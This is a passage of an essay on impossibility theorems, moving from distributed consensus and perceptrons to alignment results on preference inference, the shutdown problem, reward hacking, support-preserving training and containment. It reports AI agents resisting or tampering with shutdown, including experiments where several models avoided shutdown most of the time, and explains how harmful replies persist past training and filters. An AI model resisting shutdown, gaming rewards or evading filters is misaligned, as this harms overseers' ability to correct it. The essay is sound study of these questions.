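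They apply this to the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan for oil and gas drilling in the Shoshone National Forest while consulting the oil company, local industries and government bodies. The legal process tended to produce plans with a natural order, so a voting rule did not need to work for every possible ranking. Suppose the plans run from the least drilling to the most, and each party likes a plan less the further it is from that party's favourite. With an odd number of parties, the middle party's favourite then beats every other plan in a head-to-head vote.

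Freeborn and colleagues cite Dardashti with approval, but they think Bell's theorem is different. Bell showed that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its particles carry hidden variables and cannot influence one another faster than light. The main exceptions are theories in which the experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the hidden variables. Few physicists want to give up the remaining premises, so this theorem comes much closer to ruling out such a theory altogether. Physicists still prove theorems in Bell's style, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) reviews two decades of them, including some on whether facts are the same for all observers.

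Even Bell's theorem matters only for some purposes. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some results of this type do not constrain someone building an ordinary machine to reproduce quantum statistics. The parts of a computer can exchange signals in ways that nobody would accept in a theory of distant particles.

*Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (Laudisa 2013) is more hostile and questions the whole search for negative results. Laudisa suspects that physicists look for them partly to put off the harder job of saying what quantum theory is about. Dardashti replies that how much such a theorem matters depends on why someone wanted the goal it rules out. Someone looking for a picture of reality can reasonably value the same theorem differently from someone looking for a theory of probability.

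### Agreement among unreliable machines

Computer scientists got past one of their best-known impossibility results much faster. Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree whether to accept a payment. Each starts with a yes or no vote and exchanges messages with the others. Every machine that keeps working must eventually reach the same decision. Both decisions must be possible, which rules out the trivial solution of always deciding "no".

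Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of networked machines will agree on a decision if even one of them might crash and there is no limit on how long a message or a computation can take. Their result holds even if the network never loses a message, because the other machines can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to be working and to have reached a different decision.

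The proof has two steps. The first shows that both decisions are still possible from at least one starting position. The starting positions can be arranged in a row, from one in which every machine votes no to one in which every machine votes yes, with one vote changing at a time. If each position led to only one possible decision, two neighbours in the row would lead to different decisions. These neighbours differ only in one machine's vote. If that machine crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot tell the two positions apart, so they must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

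In the second step, the three show that whenever both decisions are possible, any waiting message can arrive at a time that keeps both possible. An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore keep the machines undecided forever, even if every message arrives and no machine crashes.

Other researchers dropped the premises one at a time. Michael Ben-Or had already dropped determinism in 1983, when an early version of the proof was circulating. In his algorithm, machines that cannot settle on a decision flip coins and try again. They could in principle keep trying forever, but the probability of that is zero. In a simplified example, three fair coins all match with probability 1/4, so the chance of 20 rounds without a match is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

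In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the premise about timing. They assumed that the network eventually starts to deliver messages within some time limit, although the machines may not know the limit or when it starts to apply. If fewer than half the machines crash, the researchers' algorithms never produce conflicting decisions, and they finish after the limit takes effect. Paxos and Raft, two procedures that many databases now rely on, similarly give up the guarantee of a decision under all conditions and keep the guarantee that the machines never disagree.

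In a 1989 survey of about a hundred impossibility proofs, Lynch asked what good such results are. Her most obvious answer was that they show when to stop trying to improve an algorithm. She expected most developers to keep trying anyway, and did not think this was necessarily stubborn, because their goals are often flexible and they may settle for something that works with high enough probability. Because of the proof, they then have to state more clearly what their system achieves. She added that researchers who prove impossibility have to say exactly which assumptions a result depends on, which they seldom do when they only design algorithms, and that some proofs lead to useful work on ways around them.

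### Barriers in complexity theory

Some theorems rule out one way of proving a statement but leave open whether the statement is true. *No-Go Theorems* (Lipton and Regan, 2013), a blog post by two computer scientists, gives the general form as "You cannot do X by an argument of type Y." A classical example is that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass, though it becomes possible with a single mark on the straightedge.

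The barriers Shimi borrows from complexity theory are of this kind. They concern whether P, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve quickly, equals NP, the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a very common style of argument cannot settle the question.

Their proof uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question of one particular type in a single step. Many proofs in the field still work, word for word, if every computer in them has the same oracle. Theorists say that such proofs relativize. As Lipton and Regan put it, these proofs treat the computer as a black box and depend only on its inputs, outputs and running time.

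Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed two oracles. The first can answer any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. This includes every problem in P and NP. This oracle removes the difference between solving and checking, so P equals NP.

The second oracle holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and reports only whether a given string is on the list. Suppose a computer has to find out whether the list contains any string of length 100. It can check a proposed string with one question, but without a proposal it may have to ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, more than a million trillion trillion. Baker, Gill and Solovay chose the list so that every fast algorithm fails at some length, so with this oracle P does not equal NP.

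P equals NP with the first oracle but not with the second. A relativizing proof would apply with both, so it cannot show either that P equals NP or that they differ. Any successful proof must therefore use some fact about how computers work that stops being true when an oracle is added.

Theorists later found proofs that do not relativize. In an interactive proof, a fast checker uses random numbers to question a powerful prover it does not trust. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the checker can verify the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers already knew of an oracle with which this is false, so a relativizing proof, which would hold with any oracle, could not have worked.

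The new proofs used the problem's internal structure by turning logical formulas into arithmetic. For example, they replaced "x and y" with x × y, and "not x" with 1 − x. This gives the right answers when 0 stands for false and 1 for true, but the checker can also put in other numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the prover sends the wrong polynomial and the checker tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the checker will notice the error at least 99.999% of the time.

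This did not settle whether P equals NP. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to arguments that use this arithmetic. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had already found a different barrier, called natural proofs, in the 1990s. It holds only if certain codes are as secure as cryptographers believe, because a proof of the type it rules out would also give a way to break them. In 2010 Ryan Williams combined several techniques to prove a more modest result about the limits of certain circuits, avoiding all three barriers. Theorists had used the barriers much as Dardashti recommends, to decide which features a new proof would need.

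Even experts can find it hard to tell which methods an impossibility result rules out. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A natural approach is to rewrite it as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly if it is not too big. A theorem rules out small linear programs based on the standard geometric description of the problem. Lipton and Regan admitted that they were confused about which other programs the theorem affects. They also pointed to two possible ways around it. One is to use an enormous linear program, which a computer can still solve quickly if it has a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution breaks. The other is to use several small programs, which might together solve the problem even though no single one can.

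### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to classify its inputs. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed its limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The standard example of these limits is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the perceptron output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong,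 so no choice of weights and threshold can compute exclusive-or.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered a wider class of machines. They allowed a perceptron to have a first layer of fixed detectors, each of which could compute any function of the image points it was connected to. They proved that a perceptron can compute whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of this problem. They also showed that a perceptron whose detectors are each limited to a fixed number of points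 cannot compute whether a figure of any size is all in one piece.

Later researchers dropped the premise that learning adjusts only one layer of weights. Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert all knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but nobody had a good general method for training them. Minsky and Papert had no theorem to support their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which others had discovered earlier. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that one can calculate how a small change to a weight in any layer would affect the error.

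Research on perceptrons was already in difficulty before the book came out in 1969, partly because of the training problem, while a rival approach that programmed computers to manipulate symbols was attracting money and students. Some researchers, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, concluded in 1996 that the familiar story, in which the book killed neural network research for more than a decade, was too simple. According to Olazaran, people came to treat the book as a decisive refutation only as the rival approach became dominant.

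Minsky and Papert gave a similar account in 1988, writing that progress had almost stopped before their book appeared because the field lacked adequate theory. They had an interest in saying so, and Papert admitted the same year that some hostility was behind their work. Their arguments had also circulated for several years before publication, so they may have contributed to the earlier slowdown. The book probably made an existing decline worse, but nobody can say by how much. To the extent that it discouraged people from trying networks with more layers, it did so through a conjecture that many readers thought was as well established as the theorems.

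### Why some results helped more than others

Results with precisely stated premises were the most useful. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson stated their assumptions about timing, crashes and determinism explicitly, so other researchers could change one and see what became possible. Coleman and Mandula were careful too, but they left out the assumption that mattered most, so a physicist who went through their five listed conditions would not have found supersymmetry.

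Impossibility results were also more useful when people could tell whether the theorem covered a new idea. A theorist with a new argument about P and NP can check whether it still works with an oracle. In 1969, readers could check just as easily whether a network had more than one layer of adjustable weights, so a vague boundary does not explain why they extended Minsky and Papert's results too far.

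Readers' goals probably also mattered, because people with an attractive alternative have less reason to check exactly what a theorem rules out. Engineers needed databases that stayed consistent, so they looked for a premise to relax. But physicists could do without a merged symmetry, and funders who doubted neural networks had another kind of AI to support.

These cases are famous partly because someone found a way around the result, so they make impossibility theorems look weaker than they are. Lipton and Regan also list perpetual-motion machines, which thermodynamics rules out. Inventors have looked for an exception for centuries without finding one.

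## What do theorems about one class of alignment methods rule out?

Alignment research has its own impossibility theorems. Many of them cover a single class of methods, so they are broader than an experiment on a few models and narrower than a claim about every possible AI. Four of them illustrate how much such theorems rule out. They concern inferring people's preferences from their behavior, building agents that let people switch them off, getting humans and AIs to agree on many objectives, and training models not to give harmful replies.

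### Learning what people want from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what the person wants. With this function, the machine could help the person do better than they would alone. Researchers usually assume that people pick the best option apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning too few steps ahead. The machine therefore has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour.

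Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine can separate a person's preferences from their irrationality by observing their behavior. They assumed that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

Suppose Ann always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. She would behave the same way whether she likes tea and chooses sensibly, likes coffee but reliably chooses the drink she likes less, or has no preference and follows a habit.

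The same trick works for any behaviour. Let R give a score of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. A rational agent with reward R picks the action with the highest score. An anti-rational agent with reward −R picks the action with the lowest score, which is the same action. An agent whose reward function scores everything 0 can also behave identically if its planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

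Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. Any explanation of Ann's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. The three constructed agents contain little else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both parts of any explanation (p, R) also takes only a few more characters of code, so the right reward function and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

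This proof assumes a programming language in which such changes are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that similar constructions still work if one also counts a program's running time, or limits the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

They also argued, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the three artificial ones, because it would have to include how strong each of a person's biases is, and why. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this argument is right, a machine that favors simple explanations will tend to choose a wrong one.

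The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity together do not determine what someone wants. Whatever a machine does using only this information, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. But the theorem does not rule out learning what people want. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that machines will need some too.

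One possible assumption is that the way someone reaches a decision reveals what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but her reasoning would reveal which of the two she wants. To use this, a machine would have to know which parts of her reasoning refer to the cards and which to Bob's behaviour, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

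Developers who use RLHF already rely on a normative assumption, because the formula they usually fit to raters' comparisons treats raters as rational apart from random errors. The theorem does not rule out RLHF, but it shows that something other than the ratings has to justify the formula. Better models do not change this, because the proof already assumes that the machine predicts perfectly what people will do. Later work has studied other assumptions. For example, Lang and colleagues asked how much developers could recover if they knew what raters believed about events the raters could not see.

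### Agents that people can switch off

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In Thornley's version (*The shutdown problem*, 2024), the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because an agent can achieve most goals better if it stays switched on.

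Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues analysed. It adds a correction to the agent's utility, the number the agent tries to maximize, so that shutting down always looks as good as carrying on. If carrying on has an expected utility of 10 and shutting down has 2, the agent gets a bonus of 8 for shutting down. The agent then gains nothing by protecting the shutdown button or pressing it.

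According to Thornley, Soares and colleagues found various ways in which such agents could still fail to be shutdownable. One weakness is that indifference removes the agent's motive to maintain the button as well as its motive to sabotage it. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1 units. The agent expects 10 units whether or not the button works, so a repair would leave it with 9.9, and it will not make the repair.

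#### Three theorems about the button

Thornley's theorems cover many designs. In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preference between two gambles does not depend on what else is on offer, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Thornley also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally, and has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

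Suppose people will press the shutdown button with probability 10% if the agent leaves it alone and 1% if the agent interferes. An agent that prefers to stay on will interfere, because that raises its chance of staying on from 90% to 99%. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to be off will try to get the button pressed. Under these conditions, the agent can be trusted to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between staying on and being off.

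The second theorem shows that useful agents will rarely be neutral about when they are shut down if their preferences are complete. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might be indifferent between discovering five facts before an early shutdown and three before a late one. It prefers four facts to three when the shutdown time is the same, so it must also prefer four facts with a late shutdown to five with an early one, which gives it a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

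Thornley considers a case where the agent can discover from zero to five facts before either shutdown time, which gives 36 pairs of an early outcome and a late one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has one in at least 30.

The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, so the time and effort that tampering takes may not deter it. Suppose an agent would rather discover five facts today and seven tomorrow than six today and five tomorrow, so it is patient enough to give up one fact now for two later. Suppose it also prefers six today and five tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer five today and seven tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown, so it will sacrifice a fact today to stay on tomorrow.

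The theorems show that an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. They do not show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. For each condition, Thornley recommends asking whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. For instance, an agent that never thinks ahead would be useless. Utility indifference violates the condition that preferences between two gambles do not depend on the other options. At first glance, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

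#### Dropping complete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. For example, someone who cannot decide between two careers will often still be undecided if one of them offers an extra hundred dollars a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have settled it. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between futures that end in shutdown at different times, while still having ordinary preferences between futures of the same length.

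In practice, the agent would choose at random how long to keep running, then do as well as it can in the time it has. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent would behave in the wider world as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tried it on more advanced ones. Their agents collect coins in a small grid, and can press a button that delays shutdown and often brings a more valuable coin within reach. Each agent plays a series of rounds in the same grid. For a coin of value c, it receives a reward of

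λᵃ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ × c/m,

where i is the number of the round, k is how many different game lengths are available, a is how often the agent has already chosen its present length, and m is the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the short game in the first two rounds, it gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again in the third round, and 1.11 times for choosing the long one. It therefore does best by using both lengths equally often. But it cannot remember its earlier choices, so the only way to manage this is to choose at random.

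Cullen and colleagues scored agents on neutrality, which measures how evenly they choose between game lengths, and usefulness, the share of the available coins they collect in a game of the length they chose. With two lengths, the maximum for each score is 1. In grids they had not seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were 11% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way with one algorithm, and 18% more useful with the other. A language model choosing among five written courses of action scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

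These are easy tests, and the agents could not have resisted a real shutdown. A forum post about the same project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. After training, the average probability that they did so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The training carried over to a situation it had not covered, but both models would still pay fairly often.

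*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), from outside Thornley's group, also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a person who sends it instructions.

#### What critics dispute

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's proof but denies that it gives much reason to fear a catastrophe. In the first theorem, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button, so Thorstad adds such a request. The request gives the agent new evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent may want to shut down. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also see a difference between obeying a request and ignoring it. Thorstad adds that an agent can sometimes disobey people without doing them catastrophic harm.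 To predict a catastrophe, one has to assume that the agent is badly mistaken about what people want or hardly cares.

This shows that the theorem needs further premises to support such a prediction, but it doesn't solve the shutdown problem. If the agent obeys because it treats the request as evidence of what people want, it needs the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. If it obeys because it cares about people's wishes, developers have to make sure it cares about them.

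Thorstad also complains that an agent that chooses its running time at random will often stop early when it could have done more good by continuing. The usefulness score doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximized that total would prefer longer games, and so might resist shutdown.

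Suppose the short game yields 2 coins and the long one 100. An agent that picks either with equal probability collects 51 on average. Thorstad is right that the loss can grow without limit as the long game becomes more valuable, though with two game lengths it never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which Thorstad also disputes.

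### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Aran Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of communication. In his model, N agents, human or AI, have M objectives, such as honesty or helpfulness. Each agent has an expectation of how well each objective will be met. The agents exchange messages and revise their expectations until, with high probability, they agree to within a small margin ε. Nayebi assumes that the agents cooperate fully, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and asks how much they must communicate even then.

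In the worst case, the number of bits they exchange is at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Roughly speaking, in the worst case, agreeing on one objective does not help with any other, so every pair of agents has to settle every objective separately. A hundred objectives then take ten times as much work as ten. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the work, although the increase is smaller if the AIs have to agree only with people.

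Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the lower bound is much larger and proportional to M × N² × D, where D is the number of situations the objectives have to distinguish. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is about a billion, and ten more facts multiply it by 1,024. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling the world, the resources required can grow exponentially in D itself when rare events matter. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits cases that its reward function scores wrongly, is unavoidable in large environments because nobody can check all the rare cases.

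Nayebi also proved that his idealized agents will eventually agree, with not much more communication than these bounds require. The bounds describe the worst case, and real objectives may be much easier to agree on. A rule such as "never delete the backups", for example, covers billions of situations without anybody having to negotiate them one by one. The conclusion about reward hacking therefore applies to attempts to get every case right, and is weaker evidence about how often a system with a sensible reward function will meet a case that matters.

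Nayebi responded by reducing the number of objectives. He chose corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, because it requires agreement on a few things instead of on all human values. His agent has five separate measures of success, in descending order of importance: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing its assigned task.

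The order is strict, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for losing the off switch. If developers simply added the measures together, a large enough task reward could outweigh everything else. For example, if preserving the switch were worth 1,000 points, a plan that disabled it and earned 1,001 extra points for the task would win. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calls utilities with such strict priorities non-Archimedean, meaning that no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another.

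Nayebi proved that the best strategy for this agent is corrigible in a game where the human and the AI each know things that the other does not. The game comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which left sequences of decisions for later work. Nayebi's guarantee extends to such sequences and to agents that the AI creates. If the agent plans imperfectly or learns its measures imperfectly, the probability of failure rises only linearly.

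The guarantee assumes that the agent has approximately the right five measures, which nobody yet knows how to ensure in a large language model. Strict priorities might also make an agent less useful. The agent will reject an action, however much it would help with the task, if a measurement error makes it look even slightly worse for the off switch. Nayebi described how much current models would lose by adopting the design as an open empirical question. His papers were due to appear at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

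### Training that makes harm rare but not impossible

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider training methods that raise or lower these probabilities but never reduce any of them to zero. They call such methods support-preserving, because the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it allows. An example is the rule

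new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for reply y, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. The exponential of a number is always positive, so a reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Dutt and colleagues say that this covers RLHF and several related methods, provided that developers do not set any probabilities to exactly zero.

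The proof is short. The chance of a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful replies. If some of them have a positive probability before training, and training multiplies each probability by a positive number, the sum is still positive.

The theorem does not give the size of that sum, and nearly everything of practical importance depends on it. Suppose a model originally gives harmful replies to one request in a thousand, and training makes them a thousand times rarer, or one in a million. Ten million replies would then include ten harmful ones on average, and if failures are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

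Ten rude answers among ten million would hardly matter, but ten sets of working instructions for a weapon might, and a single failure could be too many if an AI acting on its own does something nobody can undo. An average over all users can also hide the risk from people trying to cause harm, because they can look for the requests most likely to succeed and repeat them. If a request has a one in a thousand chance of working, someone who tries it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is also positive, but it is so small that nobody will ever see the failure.

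The premise is also very easy to meet, because language models normally give every possible sequence of words at least a tiny probability. The theorem would therefore apply even to a model that had never been trained on anything harmful. Developers can break the premise by preventing the model from choosing its least likely words, as many already do to improve the quality of its text, but the replies this makes impossible are not particularly the harmful ones.

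Dutt and colleagues also argue that safety filters with much less computing power than the model cannot always remove the remaining harmful replies while still letting useful ones through. In their experiments, filters sampled a model's possible replies to adversarial requests up to 64 times before choosing one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the largest model listed, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

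They interpret this as a floor above zero. But all the rates they list were still falling at the highest setting, and they acknowledge that they used a list of keywords to decide which replies counted as harmful. Rates of 9% or more also have little to do with the theorem, which would hold even if the rate were one in a billion.

The preprint does not claim that alignment is impossible. It suggests methods that change what a model can represent or how it reasons, instead of only how likely it is to say certain things. Such a method might violate the theorems' premise more usefully than banning unlikely words does. The preprint dates from July 2026, so it is too early to say how other researchers will judge it.

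### Asking which premise a proposal breaks

Some people value theorems like these because they can ask anyone with a new proposal which premise it breaks. Thornley's work is the best example, since he arrived at his proposal by going through his own list of conditions. The question is also useful for designs he did not have in mind. Nayebi's agent ranks the off switch above its task, so it seems to break the condition that an agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering. He doubted that developers could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough, because tampering is a complicated concept and developers cannot yet predict what their systems will do. Nayebi's guarantee does not remove this doubt, since it assumes that the agent's measures are approximately right.

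The question is less helpful when a premise is easy to break for reasons unrelated to safety, as with banning unlikely words. Breaking a premise means only that the theorem no longer applies. Thornley's second question, whether breaking it would keep the agent shutdownable, is harder and cannot be answered from his theorems.

A theorem may also depend on an important premise that is missing from its listed conditions. Thornley's first theorem has six numbered conditions, but its setting also assumes that there is no shutdown request. Dardashti found similarly that a theorem in physics can sometimes be avoided by changing the framework in which it is stated.

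A more serious objection is that the premises may not describe any system that anyone will build. Thorstad makes this case against a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents will often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function scores other situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramar built. It argues that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave.

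An unrealistic premise can make a theorem stronger. Armstrong and Mindermann assume exact knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. No machine will ever have this knowledge, but assuming it strengthens their result, because if perfect knowledge of behaviour is not enough to determine what someone wants, partial knowledge is not enough either. Nayebi's assumption of unlimited computing power also strengthens his result, though his focus on the worst case weakens it. Krakovna and Kramar's premise makes agents generalize worse than real ones do, so their conclusion may not apply to real agents.

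It is less clear how closely language models meet Thornley's conditions. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance.

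A stable preference for staying on, of the kind Thornley's first theorem describes, would poorly explain behaviour that disappears when someone clarifies the instructions. But Thornley argues that agents become more useful as they become more discriminating and patient, so developers who train for usefulness may produce agents that fit his conditions better. Researchers could check this by testing whether a model's choice between two outcomes changes when a third becomes available, and whether newer models are more consistent than older ones.

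## Do theorems about every possible AI prove more?

Thornley's theorems apply to agents with certain preferences, and the theorem by Dutt and colleagues applies to certain kinds of training. Other researchers have tried to prove something about every AI that anyone could program. Most of them rely on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers cannot work out. Its most general negative result is Rice's theorem.

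### Rice's theorem

The theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns semantic properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Never prints a 1" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no procedure for checking whether a program has it will finish with the right answer for every program.

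The proof builds on Turing's result that no general test can tell whether a program will halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain his reasoning with a story about a librarian whose catalogue states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the catalogue is wrong about that book. In the same way, a program can run any proposed halting test on its own code, then loop forever if the test predicts that it will halt, and halt otherwise.

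*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so the procedure could also determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

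This argument is valid. It assumes only that some program can cause harm in a finite time and that T harms nobody while it runs in isolation. It applies to any checker that is itself a program, however intelligent.

Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, but leave out the word "semantic" when stating it. Without that word the theorem is false, because it would mean that nobody could tell whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which builds on their work, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether people can tell if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Neither point affects the proof about harm, which relies directly on Turing's result.

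### From every program to the one that developers build

The same construction, with the harmful act replaced by printing a 1, shows that no procedure can tell for every program whether it ever prints a 1. Yet anyone can see that a program that prints 0 and then stops never prints a 1. A general procedure would have to work even on programs written to defeat it, but developers can choose to build a program that they know how to check.

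Individual programs can still be very hard to check. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. Among very simple computers with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before halting. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case. By then, people had also found a six-state machine whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. People can therefore settle many cases that no general procedure covers, but even a tiny program can be too hard to check, so a developer who wants a checkable system has to design it for checking.

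Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that it cannot help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. But programs in general-purpose languages can be verified. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core written in thousands of lines of C, meets its specification. The complexity of the world is a better reason for doubt, but that doubt is a forecast about engineering, which the theorem does not support.

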